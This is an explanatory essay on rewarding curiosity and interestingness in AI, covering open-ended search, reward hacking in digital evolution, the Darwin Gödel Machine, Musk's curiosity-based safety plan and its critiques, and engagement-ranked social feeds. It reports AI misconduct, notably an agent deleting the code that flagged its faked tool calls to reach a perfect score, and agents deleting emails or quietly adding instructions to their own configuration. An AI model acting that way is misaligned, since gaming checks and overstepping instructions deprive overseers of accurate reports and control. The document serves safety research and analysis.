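The first condition is that, for an observer who stops watching at some point, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. The second is that watching for longer improves the observer's prediction of any given future artifact. Television static fails the first condition because an observer eventually learns that it is uniform noise, and nothing harder to predict follows.

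The definition has no separate term for interest. Hughes and colleagues say the observer's choice of loss determines what is interesting, because it determines which features are worth predicting. An observer who cares only about an aircraft's shape may therefore find a series of designs endlessly interesting without noticing whether they crash.

### Whether novelty implies harm

Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, which makes it hard to foresee harmful outcomes. This is true for an observer who stops learning, such as an inspector who tests a system once and approves it forever. An inspector who keeps watching the system may be better able to predict it. The table shows two invented systems that satisfy the definition. In system A the loss is u ÷ t − 1, and in system B it is 2u − t.

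| Artifacts seen | A: loss on the next artifact | A: loss on artifact 100 | B: loss on the next artifact | B: loss on artifact 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 9 | 12 | 190 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 52 | 150 |

In both systems, seeing more artifacts makes artifact 100 easier to predict. But an inspector who keeps up with the artifacts gets steadily better at predicting the next one in system A and steadily worse in system B. The definition alone doesn't determine which kind of system a developer has built.

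Unpredictable artifacts can also be harmless. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is one of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of an open-ended system. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from, but these strategies only determined where to place stones on a board. Sheth and colleagues write that misalignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", so to describe danger they add separate measures of harm and of how well an artifact fits human values.

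The argument therefore needs another premise about how often new artifacts are harmful in a particular environment. It can work even if the system doesn't favor danger. Suppose each new artifact independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous. After 10,000 artifacts, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A system that repeats one safe design 10,000 times runs no such risk. Searches this large are realistic. FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. This is a good reason to test open-ended systems continually in fields such as biology, where a single discovery could do great damage, but a weaker reason to worry about an agent that invents kitchen tasks.

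The real incidents in the paper are less relevant to rewarding interesting behavior. In one, an agent built with the software OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost the instruction to ask first. In another, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues treat these incidents, along with changes in behavior on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as early signs of what open-ended systems might do. But the email agent was doing an ordinary task, and neither account involves a reward for novelty. The two incidents are better evidence about agents that run for a long time with little supervision.

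### Reward hacking in digital evolution

Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ones that have a fixed reward, which gives people some basis for predicting behavior. That basis can be weak, as digital evolution shows. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories of programs that surprised the researchers running them, and many of the stories involve reward hacking. The table separates what selection favored from what happened.

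| Experiment | What selection favored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual creatures | Speed over the ground | Tall bodies that fell over |
| Repairing a sorting program | Output in the right order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Repairing other programs | Output matching stored answers | A program that deleted the answers |
| Tic-tac-toe on an endless board | Wins | Moves so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory |
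| The Atari game Q*bert | Points | Repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge and dying with it |
| Robot arm with a disabled gripper | Moving a box to many different places | Hitting the box so that it forced the gripper open |
| Six-legged robot | Fast walking in many different styles | Walking upside down on its elbows |

The first five experiments rewarded an ordinary score. The most destructive behavior in the table occurred in one of them, when a program deleted the stored answers, which gave it and all its competitors a perfect score.

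Only the last two rewarded variety. The gripper case is the more worrying of the two, because the researchers had disabled the gripper on purpose and the search found a way around the restriction. But getting around a disabled part doesn't require a reward for variety. In another experiment, a robot arm had the ordinary goal of reaching a point in midair, and a software bug had disabled its main motor. The arm learned to whip its elbow around so that the momentum turned the whole robot.

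Of the work in the collection, the Innovation Engine comes closest to rewarding interest. It used neural networks to judge how interesting evolved pictures were. The University of Wyoming accepted some of the pictures for a student art exhibition and gave them an award. This result supports the networks' judgments of what is interesting, but it isn't evidence about whether rewarding interest is safe, because pictures can't do much damage.

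These stories can't show how often each kind of reward goes wrong, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. Ordinary scores are also more common in the field, so they would produce more of the failures even if they were no riskier than other rewards.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A newer case of reward hacking involves an AI system that rewrites its own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, a parent picked from the archive studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code.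 The language model inside the agents does not change.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on the benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The paper describes the new agents as "interesting", but no person or model judges how interesting they are. The search is more likely to choose agents with high benchmark scores and few offspring as parents. Favoring agents with few offspring is a mild form of exploration because it leads the search to try neglected options, but an agent gains nothing by behaving strangely.

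The reward hacking occurred in a separate experiment on a fault in the language model, which sometimes made up results for software tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations, and up to 1 more for actually using tools once the imitations had stopped.

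One agent reached 1.67 points by honest means, such as removing invented results from the text. Another reached the maximum of 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained.

Disabling a detector is a serious failure, but the reward here was an ordinary score, so the case is not evidence that rewarding interest causes it. Zhang and colleagues also found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see the code that checked for the fault. In their safety review, they report no harmful or malicious behavior, and all the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits. The full system produced better coding agents than a version that had no archive and always modified its latest agent. Comparing how often each version cheated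 would come closer to testing whether exploration makes cheating more likely.

Later systems vary in how they choose parents and what agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents using a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other recent systems let agents edit the procedure that modifies them. This could make checks easier to remove, whether agents are rewarded for being interesting or for something else.

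### Creativity and control

Hughes and colleagues argue that AI can't become superhuman across a wide range of tasks without being open-ended. A model trained on a fixed collection of human work eventually stops surprising an observer who knows that collection. To go further, it has to form ideas, test them and build on the results, as scientists do. Their examples of open-ended systems include POET, which evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that run them. Moving agents between courses produced agents that could handle courses too hard to learn through direct training.

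They also see open-endedness as useful for safety, because people will need new solutions to the problems that powerful AI creates. Their definition requires human understanding, since a system that people can no longer learn from no longer counts as open-ended for those people. But a system that people understand can still be dangerous, as a simple bomb is.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the opposing worry with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what they study and share, and progress slows. A designer of open-ended AI has to settle somewhere between these extremes, with only indirect control over what the system produces.

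Biology offers examples of both success and failure. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations by selecting the tamest ones. Australia released cane toads to deal with a problem, but the toads failed to solve it and damaged the ecosystem. Rewarding interesting behavior is less direct than the fox breeding, because it doesn't score safety and relies on the rest of the system to preserve it.

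Researchers who work on these methods disagree about the danger. Cong Lu, a co-author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, told Science News that open-endedness is "one of the most dangerous areas of machine learning", because a search for ideas may lead to unsafe ones. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford suggested that it could instead increase safety by creating agents with different interests that keep one another in check. Neither view is based on measurements of how often such systems cause harm.

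### Correcting the judge

A language model's judgment of what is interesting is also a proxy, so reward hacking is possible here too. For example, a program that learns to write tasks for the model to judge may end up writing tasks that the model rates as interesting but people do not. For OMNI, Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed, but did not test, open-endedness with human feedback, in which people rate the model's choices and developers retrain the model on those ratings as often as necessary. Ecoffet and colleagues had earlier suggested using models of human preferences to guide an open-ended search.

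The question raters answer matters as much as how often they answer it. If they are asked only whether a task is interesting, their ratings may remove trivial tasks but will also teach the judge any preference they have for dangerous ones. A separate question about safety can screen out dangerous tasks even if the judge still rates them as interesting. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the judge accepted 95 safe tasks and 20 dangerous ones. If a safety check then rejects 18 of the dangerous tasks and none of the safe ones, the dangerous share of accepted tasks falls from 17% to about 2%.

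AI models could do some of this checking. Sheth and colleagues suggest using language models to estimate both novelty and risk, and keeping a search close to behavior already known to be safe. They present these as directions for research rather than complete solutions. Staying close to familiar behavior would also rule out harmless ideas that are very different from it.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark that could measure this tradeoff. A novelty search would have to find as many different robot behaviors as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. Running the benchmark with several judges, some corrected by feedback and some not, would show how many crashes each judge prevents and how much variety is lost.

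## The proposal to make AI safe by making it curious

Researchers use curiosity to help agents learn, and Elon Musk has proposed using it to make AI safe. He launched xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, at a live audio event on Twitter in July 2023. He said there that the safest AI would probably be "maximally curious" and truthful. He reasoned that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). Dezeen quoted him calling an AI that tries to understand the universe "the best thing that I can come up with" for safety.

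In Readwise's transcript of the event, Musk also warns against programming morality into an AI directly because that morality can flip into its opposite. This is known as the Waluigi problem, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi.

His argument can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can build a superintelligence whose main goal is to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI would find a universe with people more interesting than one without them.
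3. An AI with this goal protects what it finds interesting.
4. Therefore, such an AI would protect humanity.

Musk did not state the premise about protection, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### What Musk has said since

Musk repeated the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He added that understanding the universe requires spreading intelligence, and that a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops. He also said that people would not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Patel objected that humans try to understand the universe too, but haven't expanded the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees and instead gave them protected zones.

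He said that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. He also planned to tell Grok, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness," a reminder that would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough to protect people.

Patel also pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new physics, so being good at finding the truth doesn't stop someone from serving a terrible cause. Musk replied that people stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. Even if they didn't, their work still helped the regimes.

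When Patel asked how xAI would prevent reward hacking, Musk described debugging tools that could trace a mistake or deception to its origin in training. His answer did not include a reward for curiosity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, wrote that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk had responded that safety was everyone's job.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that Musk spoke in August 2026 to employees of Cursor, a company that SpaceX had bought. Musk told them that AI will inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX has to build it before other companies do. Landymore objects that it makes no difference who builds an uncontrollable AI first. The curiosity argument would offer an answer, since the first builder might choose the AI's goals, but Musk did not make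 that argument in Landymore's account.

### Why interest may not protect people

Within days of the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) responded in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually come to harm. He argued that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people, then move on to studying simulations.

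Interest can also fade. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Another problem is that Musk compares humanity only with planets and asteroids, while a superintelligence would have many other ways to gain knowledge. Suppose Mars yields 1 unit of new knowledge a year and a city yields 10 if the AI leaves it alone. The city yields 15 if the AI cuts off its water to see what people do, and 1,000 if the AI dismantles it to build laboratories. The city is far more interesting than Mars, but an AI that maximizes knowledge would still dismantle it. Flourishing people are safe only if leaving them alone yields more knowledge than any other use of the same resources.

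Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that making AI curious is very unlikely to make it safe. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence that cared most about truth would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they add that an AI might preserve people as historical relics by keeping only their brains or a digital record.

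Musk gave his best reply in the interview with Patel. He said that eliminating humanity would free up enough resources for only a very small number of extra robots, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how people develop. In the example, an AI that already has a million laboratories might gain only 5 units from the next one, so it would keep the city. But it would still cut off the water, because 15 is more than 10. Mowshowitz also questions Musk's assumption that the robots would all be the same, because an AI that values variety could make them different.

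### Why training may not produce curiosity

Alexander's other objection is that developers don't know how to give an AI exactly the goal they want. Suppose they reward every action that seems curious, and the AI learns to uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons. Its goal might be curiosity as people understand it, or it might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Both goals could produce the same behavior in training. But a powerful AI with the second goal might destroy the solar system to be certain that it knew everything about it.

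Alexander notes that this problem affects every AI company, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to solve. An AI that follows orders is already useful for office work, so developers can practice on weaker models before they build a superintelligence. A maximally curious AI might prefer studying insects to helping with safety research. Alexander also sees little evidence for the Waluigi problem. He adds that if it were real, it would affect curiosity too, and could produce an AI that prefers dull moon rocks to people.

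Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok as an example of how hard it is to control what an AI values. In July 2025, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on X (Fortune, 2025). According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it had been instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The episode shows that telling a model to be frank doesn't make it truthful. It doesn't test the effect of rewarding curiosity, because the instruction was about what Grok should be willing to say.

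Even an AI that starts out curious might not stay that way. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can investigate the world without valuing knowledge for its own sake. It can estimate how much a piece of information would help with its other goals and investigate when that help justifies the effort. They think an AI with a curiosity drive might replace the drive with this calculation because the calculation is more efficient. It would then study people only for as long as doing so helped with its other goals.

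### Compression progress

Musk did not define "interesting", but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a formal definition years earlier. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines interestingness as the rate at which an observer learns to compress data, meaning to describe it in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, makes it possible to shorten the records of many falling objects, because one rule replaces much of the detail. An agent with this drive works as follows:

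1. It stores everything it observes.
2. A program called a compressor looks for shorter descriptions of the stored data.
3. When the compressor improves, the agent earns a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm picks the actions that it expects to lead to the largest future savings.

The table illustrates the reward with invented numbers.

| What the agent observes | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
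|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Television static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Falling objects, before it knows the law | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| The same objects, once it knows the law | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, which made it vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. In 1991 he began rewarding improvements in prediction instead, so the agent stops exploring both what it can already predict and what it can't learn to predict.

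An agent that maximizes compression progress would look for patterns it doesn't yet know but can learn. Schmidhuber sees science and art as results of the same drive. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he also argued that AI would by default find people fascinating and protect them.

*Taking the AI's Perspective* objects that the agent could get far more reward from machines that produce puzzles. Suppose a machine uses a secret 256-bit key to generate a million bits that look random. When it reveals the key, the agent can replace the whole record with the key and a short program, which saves almost a million bits. The machine can then start again with a new key. Yudkowsky put this objection to Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009.

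A designer could reply that once the compressor has learned to use such keys, it learns nothing from another one and should earn no reward. Whether the program would withhold the reward depends on how it measures progress. Even if it did, the agent could build new kinds of puzzles, which wouldn't require people either.

Schmidhuber has also given a different reason not to fear AI. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another and "not so much in frogs and humans and ants". He expects people to survive anyway, as ants have survived alongside humans. This is almost the opposite of Musk's argument, because people would be safe even though the AIs had little interest in them.

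### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau proposed another kind of curious agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and maximizes a reward from outside. He replaced that reward with knowledge, so the agent needs no teacher and aims to explore its world completely. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that this avoids an arbitrary reward, because knowledge is an objective quantity once a designer has chosen the possible worlds and their starting probabilities. Musk similarly hoped to avoid choosing a morality for the AI.

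*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes three versions. Let ξ be the probability the agent assigned in advance to everything it has observed.

- **Square:** the agent's score is −ξ.
- **Shannon:** the score is −log ξ.
- **Kullback-Leibler:** the score is the information gained about which world the agent is in.

The Square and Shannon agents both look for observations they consider unlikely. If nothing in the world is random, this helps them learn, because an unexpected observation rules out some possible worlds. But randomness can mislead them. In the alarm example, an agent rewarded for surprise chose to watch a random display.

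*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proved that the Kullback-Leibler agent doesn't treat noise as information. The agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which might reduce its need for cruel experiments but would not rule them out.

They also proved that the agent avoids inescapable traps. But human extinction would not trap the agent, because it would still have the rest of the universe to explore.

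Some objections to curious AI depend on whether its goal is to gain knowledge or to leave nothing unknown. Mowshowitz points out that the easiest way to know where humanity is going is to make sure it goes nowhere. Suppose an AI knows 60 of 100 facts about the world. If it destroys whatever the other 40 describe, it knows all the remaining facts but has learned nothing. An AI that maximizes the share of facts it knows would have a reason to do this. One that maximizes information gain would do better to learn the other 40 facts first, but it would then have no reason to preserve what they describe.

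### What experiments have tested

These arguments are about a superintelligence that pursues a single goal without limit, while the experiments used much simpler agents. Orseau and colleagues tested the Kullback-Leibler agent in toy environments. Schmidhuber cites experiments in which a curiosity reward helped agents earn outside rewards faster. These results support curiosity as a way to learn, but they don't show whether a curious agent would protect people.

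The Mario agent that killed enemies to reach new parts of a level is slightly more relevant, but those enemies were simple obstacles, and a human society would give an agent much more to learn. A better test would put a curious agent in charge of a simulated population that keeps developing in new ways. Researchers could then count how often the agent protected the population, experimented on it or destroyed it, and compare the results with those of an agent given a different reward.

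### Curiosity as one value among several

Many of the objections are weaker if curiosity isn't the AI's only goal. Alexander considers understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. Schmidhuber's framework allows for other goals. His agent maximizes interestingness when it has no outside reward to pursue or knows no way to get more of one. If the outside reward measured people's welfare, the agent would use curiosity only to choose between actions that were equally good for people.

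Adding the two goals together would protect people less than always putting welfare first. Suppose an AI's score is the knowledge it gains minus five times the harm it does. An experiment that yields 100 units of knowledge and causes 10 units of harm scores 50, so the AI would run it. If welfare always came first, no amount of knowledge could justify the harm.

Either approach requires a measure of welfare that leaves out nothing important, and a way to make the AI care about it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could in principle value everything people need to flourish, but they think it is far more likely to value something else. If developers could make an AI care about people, that would achieve most of what is needed to keep people safe, whether or not the AI was also curious.

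Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and if it started cutting people open, he could order it to stop. If he made curiosity its basic goal, he would lose that control. Alexander shares Musk's unease about giving AI one group's values, partly because doing so could permanently prevent moral progress. He hopes AI will eventually be able to reason about morality for itself, but he thinks developers first need to learn how to make it follow orders.

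## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, selects posts by how users are likely to react to them, and Facebook, Instagram and TikTok do much the same. Their feeds are the largest real-world record of selection by engagement. Nobody has built the curious superintelligence that Musk describes, but researchers have run experiments on these feeds with thousands of people.

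A ranking program changes what readers see by choosing among posts that people have already written. It also changes what people write, because they notice which posts do well and write more like them. This learning is more like the training of an agent than the ranking is.

### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens X, a model predicts how likely that person is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds up the results:

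score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In August 2026, X published the weights it uses to rank posts. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a new follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. The table applies three of these weights to two imaginary posts. One thanks volunteers for mending a park bench, and the other accuses the mayor of stealing the money for it. The probabilities that a single reader will take each action are invented.

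| Reaction | Weight | Thank-you post: chance | Points | Accusation: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 6% | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.17 | | 0.30 |

The feed ranks the accusation above the thank-you post because the reader is likely to argue with it, and replies count more than likes. If replies and likes counted equally, the thank-you post would rank first, with a score of 0.125 against 0.075 for the accusation.

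X also subtracts points for reactions that suggest a reader is unhappy. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists the August weights as −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post. If the reader is 0.4 percentage points more likely to choose "not interested" on the accusation, the accusation loses another 0.17 points and falls behind. The formula has no term for anger, so whether it favors angry posts depends on the weights and on how people react.

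*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code, explains that the weights multiply predictions of what one reader will do, not counts of what other people did. Some users wrongly concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score at all. The program then adjusts the total, for example by multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow.

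The company changes the weights often, so a study of the feed reflects the weights in use at the time. In 2023, a reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. In August 2026, it counted 10 times as much, or 40 times as much on an original post if the reader and the poster followed each other.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured what ranking by engagement favors. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

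Both sets of tweets came from the same person's account, so the comparison controls for whom people chose to follow. Otherwise, an angry feed might only mean that someone follows angry people. The differences in the table are in units of standard deviation, which measures how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| What users rated | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
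| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

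If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, since Twitter wants people to come back, but the tweets made readers both happier and angrier.

The last two rows bear most directly on whether engagement shows what people want. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet readers only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. In the terms of the Price equation, hostility covaried positively with the ranking's score, and readers' preferences don't explain why.

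The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covers one platform in one month. Hostility also differs from extremism. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment on about 2 million users, in which Twitter and outside academics found that the ranking favored right-leaning politicians and news sources. They found no evidence that it amplified politicians from extreme groups.

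Replies may explain part of the gap between what people want and what their feeds show them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users about their values in the fall of 2024 and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. It compared the two using a correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings of values to 1 for identical ones. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified ran slightly counter to users' own, at −0.15.

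The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, with a correlation of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, probably because people often reply to disagree. A ranking that gives replies a large weight could therefore create a loop in which people see posts they object to, reply angrily, and are then shown more of them. But replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the data, and Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this loop directly.

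The ranking didn't favor everything that might seem dramatic, either. The values it amplified most included following rules, a secure society and tradition. But a post expressing those values may be a complaint about someone who broke the rules, so this doesn't show that the feed was calm.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Facebook changed its feed ranking in early 2018 to favor "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being by connecting them with friends and family. Internal documents show that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and shares.

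Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how Facebook set the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments, to predict how many more posts their authors would write. The result was a point system:

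- A like earned 1 point.
- A reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text, earned 5.
- A "significant" comment, such as one with at least five different words, earned 30.

Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, for example multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers. Before this adjustment, a post with 50 likes scored 50, while one with 5 likes and 5 significant comments scored 155. The points depended on a comment's length, not its meaning, so "you should be ashamed of yourself" earned as much as an equally long message of thanks.

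The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) describes a post that this scoring rewarded. BuzzFeed, an online publisher, posted a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. The post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many of the commenters criticized BuzzFeed or argued about race. The comments alone were worth up to 480,000 points before the adjustment for closeness, if all of them were long enough. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that its articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers.

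The change partly worked as Facebook intended. Comments fell more slowly, and in most tests more people used the site each day. According to one internal memo, users also considered posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But company researchers concluded that the effects of favoring comments and reshares had outweighed this benefit, and that reshared posts contained an unusually large amount of false, toxic and violent material.

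Long comments were a poor proxy for friendly conversation, but the evidence for this comes mostly from internal memos and complaints, so it is weaker than the evidence from the Twitter audit. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

### How people learn what the feed rewards

Some political parties changed what they posted in response to the new points. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

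Under the formula for selection, it takes little pressure to move the team's posts from 50% to 80% negative. That shift multiplies the odds of a negative post by 4. If negative posts succeeded twice as often as positive ones and the team copied whatever worked, the odds would double each round, so the shift would take two rounds.

These reports are anecdotes from people with a reason to blame Facebook, and politics changed at the same time. In Spain, one security firm counted a 43% rise in insults and threats on public political pages, but this was over the 15 months after clashes about Catalan independence, which could have angered people even without a ranking program.

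*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on learning. Across 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, people who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Since popular users might differ from others in many ways, the researchers also controlled the feedback in two experiments with 240 people in total. Rewarding outrage also increased it in the experiments, as reinforcement learning would predict.

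People responded to feedback, but they also copied the norms of their network. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, they paid less attention to likes, so removing the reward might do little in a group that has already adopted the behavior.

Learning also makes the effects of ranking harder to measure. If authors write angrier posts to rank higher, those posts appear in the chronological feed as well. Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one, as Milli and colleagues did, would then understate how much anger the ranking has caused.

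### Whether feeds change political attitudes

An angrier feed doesn't necessarily make its readers lastingly angrier. The largest experiments on this took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less. The study detected no change in their political attitudes or their affective polarization, meaning how much more they dislike the other party than their own.

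Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that turning off a ranked feed might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed before, so the experiment tested the effects of turning it off for some users and on for others.

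Turning the ranked feed off changed almost nothing, as in the Meta study. Turning it on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological one. Affective polarization didn't change in either direction.

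Gauthier and colleagues think turning the ranked feed on had a different effect from turning it off because of whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, and kept following them afterwards. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. But people had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups might also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

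A shift toward conservative opinions isn't destabilizing in itself, so this experiment is better evidence that ranking has lasting effects than that ranking promotes disorder. The posts X selected also included a lot of harmless material. Entertainment accounts appeared 9 percentage points more often in the ranked feed and political activists 6 points more, while news organizations appeared 16 points less often.

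*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) tested the effect of hostile content alone. It used a browser extension to move posts with partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. After ten days, people whose feeds ranked these posts higher felt about 2 points colder toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people whose feeds ranked them lower felt about 2 points warmer.

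These results conflict less than they seem to, because replacing a whole ranking with a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much news and entertainment people see, and the effects of these changes may cancel out. Moving only the hostile posts isolates the one change that should affect hostility. On this reading, seeing more hostile posts makes people more hostile, but the effect is small over a few days, and a chronological feed is a poor way to prevent it.

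None of the three experiments tested how authors adapt to a new ranking. Each changed what a few thousand people saw, while everyone else kept writing for the old ranking. If a platform changed the ranking weights for everyone, politicians and publishers would have a reason to write differently, and the effect could be much larger. It could also fade as people found new ways to score well.

### Other ways to rank a feed

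One alternative is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the 20 or so tweets each person had rated and keeping the 10 they most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had selected.

This was because the feed had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. It had about as many attacks on the other side as before. Readers mostly objected to hostility aimed at their own side. When readers wanted two tweets equally, Milli and colleagues then ranked the less hostile one higher. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

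Nobody used either feed, so the simulation can't measure how much engagement platforms would lose by adopting them. Platforms have some experience with milder versions. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many companies already rank content partly by how they predict users would answer survey questions, and that this can make people more likely to keep using a platform. But survey answers are harder to predict than clicks because they are much rarer.

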